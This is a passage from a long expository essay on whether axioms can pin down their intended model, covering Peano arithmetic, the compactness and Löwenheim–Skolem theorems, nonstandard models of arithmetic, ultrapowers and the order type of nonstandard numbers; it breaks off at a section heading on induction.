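# Can finite axioms pin down the intended model? Gödel incompleteness, nonstandard models of arithmetic and the limits of specification

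## What would it mean for axioms to pin down a structure?

An axiom is a sentence that people adopt as a starting point for proofs. Mathematicians write lists of axioms for two purposes. Some lists are meant to describe what many structures have in common. The axioms for groups, for example, hold of the integers under addition, the rotations of a cube and much else. Other lists are meant to describe one particular structure. When Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano wrote axioms for arithmetic in the late nineteenth century, they had the ordinary whole numbers in mind, and a list that also held of something else would have missed part of what they meant. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, follow the philosopher Stewart Shapiro in calling the first sort of theory algebraic and the second non-algebraic. Computer scientists do something similar in algebraic specification,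 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* describes. They write down the required behaviour of a system as a set of sentences and take one particular structure that satisfies them as an abstract version of the system.

A list of axioms can fall short of its author's purpose in several ways. It may leave some sentence undecided, be true of several different structures, or describe something other than what the author meant. These failures can occur separately, though people often confuse them. For example, the successor theory below settles every sentence of its language and still fits infinitely many different structures.

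### Languages, structures and models

A formal language starts from a set of symbols. The main example needs only two, a constant 0 and a function symbol S for "successor", the number that comes next. Logic supplies the rest: variables, the equals sign, ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). In first-order logic, ∀ and ∃ range only over objects, while in second-order logic they can also range over properties of objects.

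A structure for this language consists of a collection of objects (its domain), an object that 0 names, and a function on the domain that S stands for. The whole numbers with "add one" form such a structure. So does a clock face, if 0 names twelve o'clock and S moves the hand forward an hour. The sentence ∀x Sx ≠ 0 is true of the whole numbers but false of the clock, because the successor of eleven is twelve, which 0 names. A structure in which every axiom is true is a model of the axioms. The intended model is the one the axioms were written to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes a nonstandard or unintended model as a misinterpretation of the sentences that still makes them true.

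Two structures are isomorphic when their objects can be matched one to one so that the named elements, functions and relations agree. The even numbers, with S read as "add two", are isomorphic to the whole numbers, with S read as "add one", because we can match 0 with 0, 2 with 1, 4 with 2, and so on. Isomorphic structures make exactly the same sentences true, so no axiom can distinguish them. Button and Walsh describe a "push-through" construction that makes an isomorphic copy of any structure by swapping its objects one for one for other objects and carrying the functions and relations across. Axioms can therefore fix a structure only up to isomorphism, at most.

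A theory is a set of sentences in a fixed language, and its axioms are the members of that set (Heck, 2022, *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*). Logicians call a theory categorical if all its models are isomorphic. For example, the theory whose only axiom is ∀x∀y x = y, in a language with no nonlogical symbols, is categorical because its models are the structures with exactly one object, and these are all isomorphic.

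A proof is a finite sequence of steps that starts from the axioms and follows fixed rules, so a machine could check it. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation has a proof. The one-object theory is complete, but group theory is not, because its axioms neither prove nor refute that x · y = y · x for all x and y.

### The successor axioms, one at a time

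In the dialogue *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, builds up the axioms for 0, 1, 2 and so on. One speaker knows what numbers are, and the other is a logician who claims never to have heard of them. The logician keeps proposing structures that satisfy all the axioms so far but are plainly not the numbers.

At the start there is only an object 0 and the condition that every object has a successor. (First-order logic builds both into the notion of a structure for this language.) The logician proposes two objects, each the successor of the other, so that SS0 = 0. An axiom excludes this loop back to 0:

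∀x Sx ≠ 0

The logician now bends the chain back to 1 instead: 0, 1, 2, then 1 again. Here 0 and 2 share a successor, which the next axiom forbids:

∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)

With both axioms in force the chain from 0 can never return to a number already on it, so it runs on forever. But a second chain could still stand beside it, with a first member of its own. A third axiom allows only one starting point:

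∀x (x ≠ 0 → ∃y x = Sy)

Anything outside the 0-chain must now have a predecessor, which must have its own predecessor, and so on, so each remaining piece either forms a loop or extends forever in both directions. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, gives an example with both. It adds two pieces to the ordinary chain: a loop of three objects, where B succeeds A, C succeeds B and A succeeds C, and an endless row …, −2*, −1*, 0*, 1*, 2*, …. The whole structure satisfies all three axioms.

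The axiom ∀x x ≠ SSSx rules out the three-element loop, since x = SSSx is true of A, B and C and false of every ordinary number, but it still allows a loop of four. Ruling out every loop with axioms of this form takes an infinite list, because a list that stops at length n allows a loop of n + 1. A short program could still print the infinite list line by line. A theory is computably axiomatized if a program can list its axioms in this way, whether there are finitely or infinitely many.

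These axioms still allow the endless row, since each of its members has a predecessor, no two share a successor, and following successors never leads back to the same member. *A simple model for a weak system of arithmetic* (Barnes and Monro, 1974) gives the full list of models: the ordinary chain together with any number of separate rows, from none to infinitely many, each a copy of the integers.

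No additional first-order axiom that is true of the ordinary chain can get rid of the rows. The proof appears in Dougherty (2012), *Math 260A*, a set of notes from a logic course by Sam Buss. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without leaving any out. The 0-chain is countable, and so is each row. A model with uncountably many objects must therefore have as many rows as objects, so two models of the same uncountable size have equally many rows, which makes them isomorphic. Suppose the theory left some sentence undecided. Then the sentence would be true in one model and false in another, and by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, one could choose both models to have the same uncountable size. But those models would be isomorphic and would have to agree on the sentence, so the theory is complete. Every first-order sentence about successor that is true of the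 ordinary chain is therefore already a theorem, and is also true in the models with extra rows.

The logician in the dialogue rules out the rows by moving to second-order logic. The new axiom is that, for every property P, if 0 has P and the successor of anything with P also has P, then everything has P. Lying on the 0-chain is one such property. 0 lies on it, and so does the successor of anything on it, so by the axiom everything does. Dedekind proved that, with induction in this form, the axioms have only one model up to isomorphism, provided that "every property" covers every collection of objects in the domain.

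### Peano arithmetic

First-order Peano arithmetic, PA for short, is the usual first-order theory of the whole numbers. Its language adds +, × and < to 0 and S. Apart from induction it has eight axioms, which Heck lists as follows (with "for all x" and "for all y" understood):

- Q1: Sx ≠ 0
- Q2: Sx = Sy → x = y
- Q3: x + 0 = x
- Q4: x + Sy = S(x + y)
- Q5: x × 0 = 0
- Q6: x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- Q7: x ≠ 0 → ∃y x = Sy
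- Q8: x < y if and only if ∃z y = Sz + x

On their own, these eight axioms form Robinson arithmetic, or Q. Q proves every true equation between particular numbers, such as 2 × 2 = 4, but it is weak on general statements. For example, it does not prove that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this with a model that contains the ordinary numbers and one further object, Augustus Caesar, who is his own successor. Any sum or product involving Caesar equals Caesar, except that Caesar times 0, in either order, is 0. Heck checks that all eight axioms hold in this model.

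PA repairs this with induction, in the form of a schema, which is a template with a gap for a formula φ:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

Each formula substituted into the induction schema gives one axiom. For example, Q cannot prove 0 + x = x, but induction can. By Q3, 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx by Q4. The induction axiom for this formula then proves the law for every x. Induction on the formula x ≠ Sx rules out Caesar in the same way. Induction on x ≠ SSSx rules out the three-element loop, because 0 ≠ SSS0 by Q1, and if Sx = SSSSx, then x = SSSx by Q2. PA therefore needs no separate axioms to rule out loops.

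Induction takes up infinitely many axioms here because first-order logic cannot generalize over properties. The nearest substitute is to assert induction separately for each formula. Peter Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (2013) argues for admitting all of them because a formula built from 0, successor, addition, multiplication and logical symbols ought to express a definite arithmetical property. The resulting list is infinite, but PA is still computably axiomatized because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, a routine mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is on the list.

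The schema is weaker than the second-order axiom. Formulas are finite strings, so a program can list them all, but there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers, and most of them correspond to no formula. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* illustrates the difference by imagining someone who answers yes or no to each object, with yes for 0, yes for the successor of anything that got a yes, and no for at least one object. The second-order axiom rules out every such pattern of answers, even a random one, while the schema rules out only those that a formula describes. PA therefore also allows extra numbers, in a more elaborate arrangement than a single row.

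### Two theorems about first-order logic

Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem in his 1929 dissertation, which he published in 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. The theorem is that first-order logic has proof rules that can derive, from a theory's axioms, every sentence true in all of the theory's models. The rules are also sound, meaning they never lead from truths to a falsehood, so a sentence is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model.

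A year later Gödel published the incompleteness theorems. The first, in its modern form, is that every consistent, computably axiomatized theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable. This is compatible with the completeness theorem because "complete" has a different meaning in each. The 1929 theorem is about the rules of proof, and the 1931 theorem is about what a given set of axioms settles. Group theory illustrates this without any arithmetic. The law x · y = y · x holds for the integers under addition but fails for rearrangements of three objects, so the group axioms leave it open even though the rules of proof are complete. Likewise, if PA leaves a sentence undecided, the completeness theorem implies that the sentence is true in some model of PA and false in another, and these two models cannot be isomorphic.

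Some theories about numbers are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for the first-order arithmetic of the real numbers, which has both operations.

The compactness theorem, which Anatolii Mal'tsev first gave for first-order languages of every kind in 1938, is that if every finite part of a first-order theory has a model, then the whole theory has a model. Equivalently, whatever follows from a first-order theory follows from finitely many of its axioms. The completeness theorem makes this second version unsurprising, since a proof can cite only finitely many premises. No finite list of first-order sentences can therefore replace the successor theory's infinite family of axioms against loops. Such a list would follow from finitely many of the original axioms, but any finite number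 of those axioms still allow a long enough loop.

### Four readings of the question

Someone who asks whether axioms can pin down the numbers may want any of four things.

Axioms are usually said to pin down a structure if all their models are isomorphic, in which case the theory is called categorical. Whether a theory is categorical depends on its logic as well as its axioms, as the change from first-order to second-order induction shows. *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) emphasises this dependence and adds that mathematicians can single out a structure without a categorical theory, by constructing one example and taking everything isomorphic to it. On this view, the resources that prove the example exists are enough. This seems to describe how mathematicians work, but it moves the problem to set theory, where the construction takes place,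 and a sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of "set".

A different requirement is that the axioms settle every sentence. Categorical axioms do this in one sense, because their models are all isomorphic and so agree on every sentence. Button and Walsh report that historians find it unclear whether early figures such as Dedekind and Oswald Veblen wanted uniqueness for its own sake or for the sake of this agreement. A theory can also settle every sentence without being categorical, as the successor theory does, since it has many non-isomorphic models. Even when all models agree on a sentence, the axioms may not prove or refute it. In first-order logic they always do, by the completeness theorem, but Heck notes that the theorem fails for second-order logic on its standard reading.

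Perhaps the questioner wants the axioms to pin down particular objects and not just a pattern. Set theorists have two well-known ways of building the numbers out of sets, both starting with the empty set as 0. John von Neumann's 2 is the set whose members are 0 and 1, and Ernst Zermelo's 2 is the set whose only member is 1. Paul Benacerraf observed in 1965 that the choice makes no difference to arithmetic. The push-through construction shows that, for any object, there is a model isomorphic to the intended one in which "27" names that object, so no axioms in any logic could pin down particular objects. Shapiro replies that "27" names a place in an abstract structure, one that exists whether or not anything occupies it. Button and Walsh doubt that this helps, because it is no clearer why "27" should refer to that place than to any other abstract thing.

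The remaining demand is that the terms in the axioms connect to things in the world. Hilary Putnam imagined that there were exactly as many cats as cherries. He reinterpreted "cat" to mean cherries and changed the meanings of other words so that every true sentence stayed true. The common reply is that cats, not cherries, have caused people to use the word "cat" as they do. If this causal link fixes the word's reference, the reinterpretation is a mistake. But the link is a fact about speakers and cats, and adding sentences to a theory would not create it. Moritz Pasch made a related point about geometry in 1882, when he insisted that people can learn from the axioms how the concepts "point" and "line" are related, but not what the words mean.

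The logician in *Logical Pinpointing* holds that the axioms are what make "numbers" a meaningful word. This claim is about a pattern, and the dialogue treats whether apples follow that pattern as a separate, physical question. Two apples and two more make four in a bowl because apples do not appear or vanish there, while two clouds that collide may form one bigger cloud. Someone has to look at the bowl to know whether its contents behave like apples or like clouds, and the number could still change if someone takes an apple.

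## Which structures can a finite list of first-order axioms pin down?

A finite list of axioms is equivalent to a single sentence, since ∧ can join them. If a language has finitely many symbols, a single sentence can pin down any finite structure in that language, as the axiom of the one-object theory does. No first-order sentence can pin down an infinite structure.

### Finite structures

Take the loop of three objects that the successor axioms had to exclude, and consider it on its own, in a language whose only symbol is S. With ∨ for "or", this sentence pins it down:

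∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z ∧ ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z) ∧ Sx = y ∧ Sy = z ∧ Sz = x)

The inequalities require at least three objects, the part beginning with ∀w rules out a fourth, and the equations fix every successor. In any model, we can match x, y and z with the loop's A, B and C. The successors agree under this matching, so the model is isomorphic to the loop.

The same method works for any finite structure. It uses one variable for each object, a clause that excludes further objects, and a full list of how the relations and functions apply to the objects. The resulting description can be very long, since for a group with n elements it includes the whole multiplication table, which has n² entries. *Describing groups using first-order language* (Maehara, 2013) studies classes of finite groups with much shorter descriptions, whose length grows only like a power of log n.

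For each finite structure, there is a first-order sentence that pins it down up to isomorphism, but no first-order theory has exactly the finite structures as its models. For every n, there is a sentence that is true when there are at least n objects. Suppose a theory has finite models of unlimited size, and add all of these sentences to it. Every finite part of the enlarged theory is true in a large enough finite model of the original theory, so by compactness the whole enlarged theory has a model, which must be infinite.

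### Why infinite structures escape

Georg Cantor proposed in the 1870s that two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. He found that infinite sets can differ in size. The whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers, but not with the real numbers, which are uncountable. An isomorphism is such a pairing, so isomorphic structures have the same size.

First-order axioms have almost no control over infinite size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* traces this discovery to Leopold Löwenheim, who proved in 1915 that a first-order sentence with a model has a countable one, and to Thoralf Skolem, who extended the result to whole sets of sentences in 1922. In their modern form, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems cover any first-order theory in a countable language:

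- Downward: every infinite model contains a countable model in which exactly the same sentences are true.
- Upward: if the theory has an infinite model, it has a model of every infinite size.

The University of Waterloo's *Downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* gives a short proof of the downward theorem. Whenever it is true in the model that for every x there is a y with some property, we choose a function that gives one such y for each x. For example, between any two different real numbers there is another, and the function can give their midpoint. We then start with a few objects and apply all the chosen functions repeatedly. The language has only countably many formulas, so there are countably many functions, and they produce only countably many objects. Whenever the original model has an object with some property definable from these objects, one of them has that property too, so the same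 sentences are true in the smaller model.

The upward theorem is the best-known application of the compactness theorem, according to lecture notes from the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. To prove it, we add as many new names to the language as the model should have objects, and an axiom c ≠ d for each pair of distinct names. Any finite part of the expanded list of axioms uses only finitely many new names, and any infinite model of the original axioms has enough objects for them. By compactness, the whole list has a model, which is at least as large as we wanted. The downward argument, started from the named objects, then reduces it to the right size.

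An infinite structure therefore satisfies the same first-order sentences as structures of other sizes, which cannot be isomorphic to it. Adding axioms does not help, because the theorems also apply to infinite lists, including the list of every first-order sentence true of the structure.

Moving to a more expressive logic can help. nLab's *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* notes that the theorem fails in second-order logic, where a categorical set of axioms for the real numbers exists. But Per Lindström proved in 1969 that, under mild conditions on what counts as a logic, any logic more expressive than first-order logic must lose either compactness or the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem.

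### Skolem's paradox

Skolem noticed that his theorem has an odd consequence for set theory. Mathematicians usually formulate set theory as a list of first-order axioms called ZFC, from which they can prove that uncountable sets exist. If ZFC has a model, it has a countable model M. Some object m in M then satisfies the formula for "uncountable set", even though M has only countably many objects that could be members of m.

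This is not a contradiction, because the formula for "uncountable" is true of m in M when no object in M pairs the whole numbers with the members of m. Such pairings exist, but only outside M. This can happen even if the objects in M are real sets and its membership relation is real membership.

Skolem gave essentially this explanation in 1922, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that mathematicians generally accept it. The explanation is still somewhat uncomfortable, because no further first-order axioms could exclude M's interpretation of "uncountable" without excluding the intended one too. Putnam later used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in an argument about what fixes the meaning of mathematical words.

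### One model of a given size

Since first-order axioms cannot fix an infinite size, the next best thing is a theory with only one model of some given size. Cantor found an example, the dense orders without endpoints. The axioms, with "for all" understood, are:

- ¬ x < x
- (x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z
- x < y ∨ x = y ∨ y < x
- x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)
- ∃y y < x
- ∃y x < y

The rational numbers satisfy these axioms, and so do the real numbers. Cantor proved that all countable models are isomorphic. The usual proof, the back-and-forth argument, builds the isomorphism one pair at a time. We number the objects of one model a₀, a₁, a₂, … and those of the other b₀, b₁, b₂, …, and pair a₀ with b₀. Then we take the lowest-numbered a without a partner. It lies to the left of all the paired a's, to the right of them all, or between two neighbouring ones. Because the other order is dense and has no endpoints,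 some b lies in the corresponding position, and we pair the two. Next, we take the lowest-numbered b without a partner and find an a for it in the same way. By going back and forth, we eventually pair every object in both models, and each step preserves the order.

The argument fails for uncountable models. For example, placing a copy of the rational numbers after all the real numbers gives an order that satisfies the axioms and has the same size as the real numbers. It is not isomorphic to the real numbers, because some of its intervals are countable, while every interval between two distinct real numbers is uncountable.

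Even so, the six axioms settle every sentence of their language. The proof is the same as for the successor theory, except that it uses countable models instead of uncountable ones. The fractions and the real numbers therefore satisfy the same first-order sentences about order, even though the fractions have gaps, such as the one at √2, and the real numbers have none.

The successor theory has the reverse pattern. Its uncountable models of any one size are all isomorphic, but its countable models can have any finite number of extra rows, including none, or infinitely many. Requiring from outside the axioms that the model be countable therefore pins down the fractions but not the whole numbers with successor. It does not pin down the intended model of PA either, because PA has many countable models with extra numbers.

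### One model in a restricted class

Instead of fixing a size, one can fix a class of structures in advance and look for an axiom that singles out one member. This works well for the integers. A commutative ring is a structure in which one can add, subtract and multiply, but not always divide, under the usual laws of algebra. It is finitely generated if some finite list of its elements yields all the others through addition, subtraction and multiplication. The integers are a finitely generated commutative ring because they all come from 1.

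Aschenbrenner, Khélif and colleagues (2016) prove in *The logical complexity of finitely generated commutative rings* that for every finitely generated commutative ring, some first-order sentence singles it out among finitely generated rings. They credit Gabriel Sabbagh with a direct argument for the integers, from 2004.

Fast-growing functions give one way to see how this is possible. The language of rings has no symbol for order, but a slide from a talk by the logician André Nies gives a formula that defines it: x ≤ y if and only if y is x plus a sum of four squares. A finite set of arithmetic axioms strong enough to prove the basic facts about powers can be joined into one sentence. Suppose this sentence is true in a finitely generated ring that has extra elements besides the ordinary integers. At least one generator must be an extra element, since ordinary integers generate only ordinary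 integers. Let a be the largest generator, ignoring signs. Any element produced from the generators by finitely many additions, subtractions and multiplications is below aⁿ for some ordinary integer n. But the ring also contains aᵃ, which is larger than all of these powers. So no finitely generated ring with extra elements can satisfy the sentence.

Without multiplication, no first-order sentence can single out the integers among finitely generated groups. Aschenbrenner and colleagues note that the same is true of every infinite abelian group. For the integers, this can be shown with a group whose elements each pair an integer with an hour on a p-hour clock, where the two parts are added separately. Given any first-order sentence about addition that is true of the integers, this group also satisfies it for every large enough prime p. The group is finitely generated, but it is not isomorphic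 to the integers, because adding one hour p times leads back to the start, whereas repeatedly adding a nonzero integer never leads back to zero.

Fields, which are rings that allow division by anything except 0, took longer. Mathematicians had asked since the 1970s whether first-order sentences can distinguish all finitely generated fields. Thomas Scanlon published a proposed proof, but Florian Pop found a mistake in it, and the problem was still open in 2016. Dittmann and Pop (2020), in *Characterizing finitely generated fields by a single field axiom*, then proved that for each finitely generated field K, some first-order sentence is true in exactly those finitely generated fields that are isomorphic to K.

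Their theorem is unconditional except for fields of characteristic 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0) that have more than three algebraically independent elements, meaning elements that no polynomial equation connects. For those fields, the proof assumes resolution of singularities, which is roughly the hypothesis that one can replace any shape given by polynomial equations with a smooth version. Geometers have proved this hypothesis up to dimension three.

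None of this contradicts the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, because "finitely generated" is not a first-order condition, as Maehara points out. If some first-order theory had exactly the finitely generated rings as its models, the integers would be an infinite model, so by the upward theorem the theory would also have an uncountable one. But a finitely generated ring is always countable, because there are only countably many ways to combine finitely many generators. The single axiom for the integers therefore depends on a condition stated in ordinary mathematical language that already contains the idea of finitely many steps, so the axiom does not explain that idea.

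### Does it matter that the list is finite?

A theory is finitely axiomatizable if some finite list of sentences in its own language has the same consequences. Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved in 1952 that PA is not finitely axiomatizable. Any finite list of PA's theorems follows from induction for formulas up to some fixed complexity, measured by how often ∀ and ∃ alternate. Induction for more complex formulas always proves theorems that this restricted induction cannot.

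Finitely axiomatized theories of arithmetic can have unintended models too, so PA's are not due to its infinite list of axioms. Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms and allows even more models than PA. ACA₀ is a closer comparison because it proves exactly the same sentences about numbers as PA. It has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers, and it asserts that a set exists for each condition that a formula can express without ∀ or ∃ over sets. It is finitely axiomatizable, but some of its models still contain extra numbers.

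There is a general method for replacing an infinite list of axioms with a finite one. Pakhomov and Visser (2017), in *On a question of Krajewski's*, give a proof of the underlying theorem, which is due to Stephen Kleene, William Craig and Robert Vaught. It applies to any theory that has no finite models and whose axioms can be listed by a program. If we add one new symbol for a relation between two objects, some single sentence in the larger language implies every axiom of the theory, and proves nothing in the old language that the theory didn't already prove. The new symbol provides just enough set theory to code formulas and define when a formula is true. Finitely many rules define truth (for example, a sentence with ∧ is true when both its parts are), and one more clause requires every axiom on the program's list to be true.

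Craig and Vaught also showed that every model of the original theory becomes a model of the new sentence once we interpret the extra symbol suitably. So the finite version fits the same structures as the infinite one, including, for PA, those with nonstandard numbers.

The simplest case is an infinite set with no relations except equality. Its axioms are the sentences "there are at least n objects", one for each n. No finite list of axioms in that language is enough, because any finite number of these sentences are also true of a large enough finite set. With a symbol < for order, a single sentence saying that < is an order with no greatest object is enough. Adding only symbols for properties of single objects would not help, because a sentence with only equality and such symbols has a finite model if it has any model, a result of Skolem's that Pakhomov and Visser cite.

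The theory of a bare infinite set is also as close to categorical as the theory of an infinite structure can be in first-order logic. It has exactly one model of each infinite size, up to isomorphism, because any two sets of the same size can be paired off and there are no relations for the pairing to preserve. Adding < to make the axioms finite loses this uniqueness, since the whole numbers and the fractions are non-isomorphic orders of the same size, both without a greatest element.

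This trade-off is unavoidable, because Boris Zilber proved that no theory with only infinite models, and exactly one of each infinite size, is finitely axiomatizable. According to *Zilber's notion of logically perfect structure* (2023), Gregory Cherlin, Leo Harrington and Alistair Lachlan found another proof using the classification of finite simple groups, and Zilber later completed one that avoided it. The infinite part of the list is needed only to rule out finite models. According to *Simple Homogeneous Structures and Indiscernible Sequence Invariants* (2024), Ehud Hrushovski proved that finitely many axioms are enough for any such theory once we add the sentences "there are at least n objects" for every n.

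Zilber's theorem needs the assumption that a theory has one model of every infinite size. The dense orders have a finite list of axioms and one countable model, but many models of the same uncountable size. Peretyat'kin (1980), in *Example of an ω1-categorical complete finitely axiomatizable theory*, constructed a complete theory with finitely many axioms and exactly one model of each uncountable size. By Zilber's theorem, its countable models cannot all be isomorphic. The successor theory also has one model of each uncountable size, but it needs infinitely many axioms to rule out loops.

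## Why do the axioms of arithmetic allow extra numbers?

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems imply that PA has uncountable models, which are too big to be isomorphic to the ordinary numbers. A short argument from the compactness theorem shows that PA also has countable unintended models.

### A number larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on

A standard number is one that we reach from 0 by finitely many steps of adding one. Each has a name in the language of PA, such as SSS0 for 3, and logicians call these names numerals. Now add a new constant c to the language, and add to PA the infinite list of axioms

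c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

The ordinary numbers cannot satisfy the whole list. If c names a million, for instance, the axiom c > 1,000,000 is false. But by compactness, the whole list has a model if every finite part of it does. One finite part might contain some PA axioms together with c > 0, c > 5 and c > 1,000. The ordinary numbers satisfy these if c names 1,001. They satisfy any other finite part in the same way, with c naming the number after the largest numeral in it. The whole list therefore has a model, M.

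M is a model of PA because the axioms of PA are on the list. The object that c names in M is larger than every standard number. M is therefore not isomorphic to the standard numbers, since an isomorphism would have to match this object with a standard number larger than all the standard numbers. If M is uncountable, the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem gives a countable model of the same sentences. We can then drop the name c from the language, and the object it named remains in the model. *Introduction to Peano Arithmetic* (van Oosten, 1999) gives this proof directly after listing the axioms, with c ≠ n in place of c > n.

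A model of PA with extra elements like this is called a nonstandard model, and the extra elements are called nonstandard numbers. They are infinite in the sense that each is larger than every ordinary natural number, but whatever PA proves about all numbers is true of them. Each has a successor, is either even or odd, and is a product of primes, as PA defines those terms.

### Adding every truth

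The extra numbers remain even if we replace PA with the strongest first-order theory available, true arithmetic, which consists of every first-order sentence true of the ordinary numbers. The same proof works. We again add sentences saying that c is larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any finite part of this longer list is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one, as the University of Colorado's *Applications of Compactness* shows. The resulting model agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence in the language of arithmetic, but it also contains a number larger than all of them.

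Enriching the language does not rule out nonstandard numbers either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* considers the suggestion that our beliefs about real numbers and sets might fix what we mean by "number". If we state those beliefs in first-order logic, the compactness theorem still applies, so the set of all truths in the larger language also has models with nonstandard numbers.

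Skolem (1934) proved the result for true arithmetic in *Über die Nicht-charakterisierbarkeit der Zahlenreihe mittels endlich oder abzählbar unendlich vieler Aussagen* (roughly, "On the impossibility of characterizing the number series by finitely or countably infinitely many statements"). The full German title also specifies statements with variables for numbers only, which is the first-order restriction. Felscher (1997), in *non-standard models*, finds the idea already in a 1929 paper, where Skolem objected that induction relies on the notion of a set or property, which a formalist must in turn characterize by rules. Skolem's 1933 paper then dealt with finite systems of axioms. Felscher also quotes the logician Hao Wang, who thought that Dedekind had anticipated the point in an unpublished letter.

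### A nonstandard model made of sequences

The compactness proof shows that M exists without showing what its objects are. The ultrapower construction is more concrete, and Skolem's own method was an early relative of it. Its objects are infinite sequences of ordinary numbers, which we add and multiply term by term. The constant sequence (3, 3, 3, …) plays the part of 3, and the other standard numbers have constant sequences too. The extra number is

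c = (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, …)

The sequence c is larger than (3, 3, 3, …) everywhere except in its first four places, and larger than (1000, 1000, 1000, …) everywhere except in its first 1,001. If we ignore finitely many exceptions, c is larger than every standard number.

Ignoring finitely many exceptions is not quite enough, though. Neither of the sequences (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is zero, but their product is, and PA proves that this never happens with numbers. We need a rule for deciding which places count when two sequences disagree. The rule takes the form of a collection of sets of places, the "large" sets, with these properties:

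- for every set of places, either it or the set of remaining places is large, but not both
- every set that contains a large set is large
- the places that two large sets have in common form a large set
- no finite set is large

Such a collection is called a nonprincipal ultrafilter. Two sequences count as the same number if they agree on a large set of places, and one is smaller than another if it is smaller on a large set of places. Either the odd-numbered places or the even-numbered places form a large set, so one of the alternating sequences equals 0 and the other equals 1.

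Jerzy Łoś proved that a first-order sentence is true of the new structure exactly when it is true at a large set of places. Since there is a copy of the ordinary numbers at every place, the new structure satisfies all of true arithmetic. Krajíček's *Non-standard models and the ultrapower construction* (2011) develops the construction from the beginning with all the proofs.

One can calculate with c. Its double is (0, 2, 4, 6, …), its square is (0, 1, 4, 9, …), and half of it, rounded down, is (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, …). Whether c is even depends on whether the places holding even numbers or those holding odd numbers form a large set. The usual proof that a suitable collection of large sets exists relies on the axiom of choice and does not identify a particular collection, so even this model is not fully concrete. The model is also uncountable, whereas combining the compactness proof with the downward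 theorem gives countable models.

### How the extra numbers line up

A nonstandard model of PA must have more than one endless row of extra numbers after the ordinary ones, because a single row is not compatible with addition. People often picture just one row, as in the simplest unintended model of the successor theory. That structure does satisfy every true first-order sentence about <. Urquhart (2003), in *Order type of non-standard models*, found this result in an editorial note to Skolem's 1934 paper. The note credits it to Tarski's seminar in Warsaw in 1927/28. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* first pictures a single row, then makes the same correction.

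The true arrangement follows from a few theorems of PA, which Open Logic Project's *Models of PA* goes through in turn.

For each standard n, PA proves that the only numbers up to n are 0, 1, …, n, so no extra number can be smaller than a standard one. Since PA also proves that one of any two different numbers is smaller, every extra number comes after all the standard ones.

Let a be an extra number. It has a successor a + 1 and, since it is not 0, a predecessor a − 1. If either were standard, a would be too, so both are extra. The same goes for a + 2, a − 2 and so on, so a belongs to a row of extra numbers ordered like the integers. Two extra numbers are in the same row when they differ by a standard number. Of any two different rows, one comes entirely before the other.

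There is no last row. Since a is larger than every standard n, a + a is larger than every a + n, so it is in a later row than a.

There is no first row either. PA proves that every number is even or odd, so a is either d + d or d + d + 1 for some number d. If d were standard, a would be too, so d is nonstandard. By the previous step, d + d is in a later row than d. Since a is in the same row as d + d, d is in an earlier row than a.

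Finally, there is a row between any two rows. Let a and b be in different rows, with a < b, and let m be their average, rounded down if necessary. If m were in the row of a, it would be a + n for some standard n. Then a + b would be either 2a + 2n or 2a + 2n + 1, so b would be a + 2n or a + 2n + 1, which would put b in the row of a. For the same reason, m can't be in the row of b. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* avoids the rounding by picking an even number from each row.

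The rows therefore form a dense order without endpoints. A countable nonstandard model has countably many rows, so by Cantor's theorem they have the same order as the fractions. The model consists of 0, 1, 2, … followed by a copy of the integers for each fraction, which *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) abbreviates as ℕ + ℚℤ. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that for any fraction p/q there is an extra number roughly p/q times as large as c, and each such fraction gives a different row. But c × c is larger than all of these numbers, because it is larger than n × c for every standard n.

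Addition alone forces this pattern. According to *Interpretations of Linear Orderings in Presburger Arithmetic* (2019), the rows form a dense order without endpoints in every nonstandard model of the theory of addition without multiplication.

In his 1934 paper, Skolem mentioned that the new structures are of a "higher order type" than the ordinary numbers but did not describe the order. Urquhart traces the full description to Leon Henkin, who stated it without proof at the end of a 1950 article. Henkin wrote that the rows are ordered like the "irrationals", but he must have meant "rationals", since a countable model cannot contain uncountably many rows. John Kemeny may have been the first to publish a proof in a journal, in 1958.

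All countable nonstandard models are therefore isomorphic as orders, but they can still differ in how + and × work. These operations are also much harder to compute than the order, since Tennenbaum's theorem shows that no program can compute either of them in any countable nonstandard model of PA.

### Why induction does not remove them

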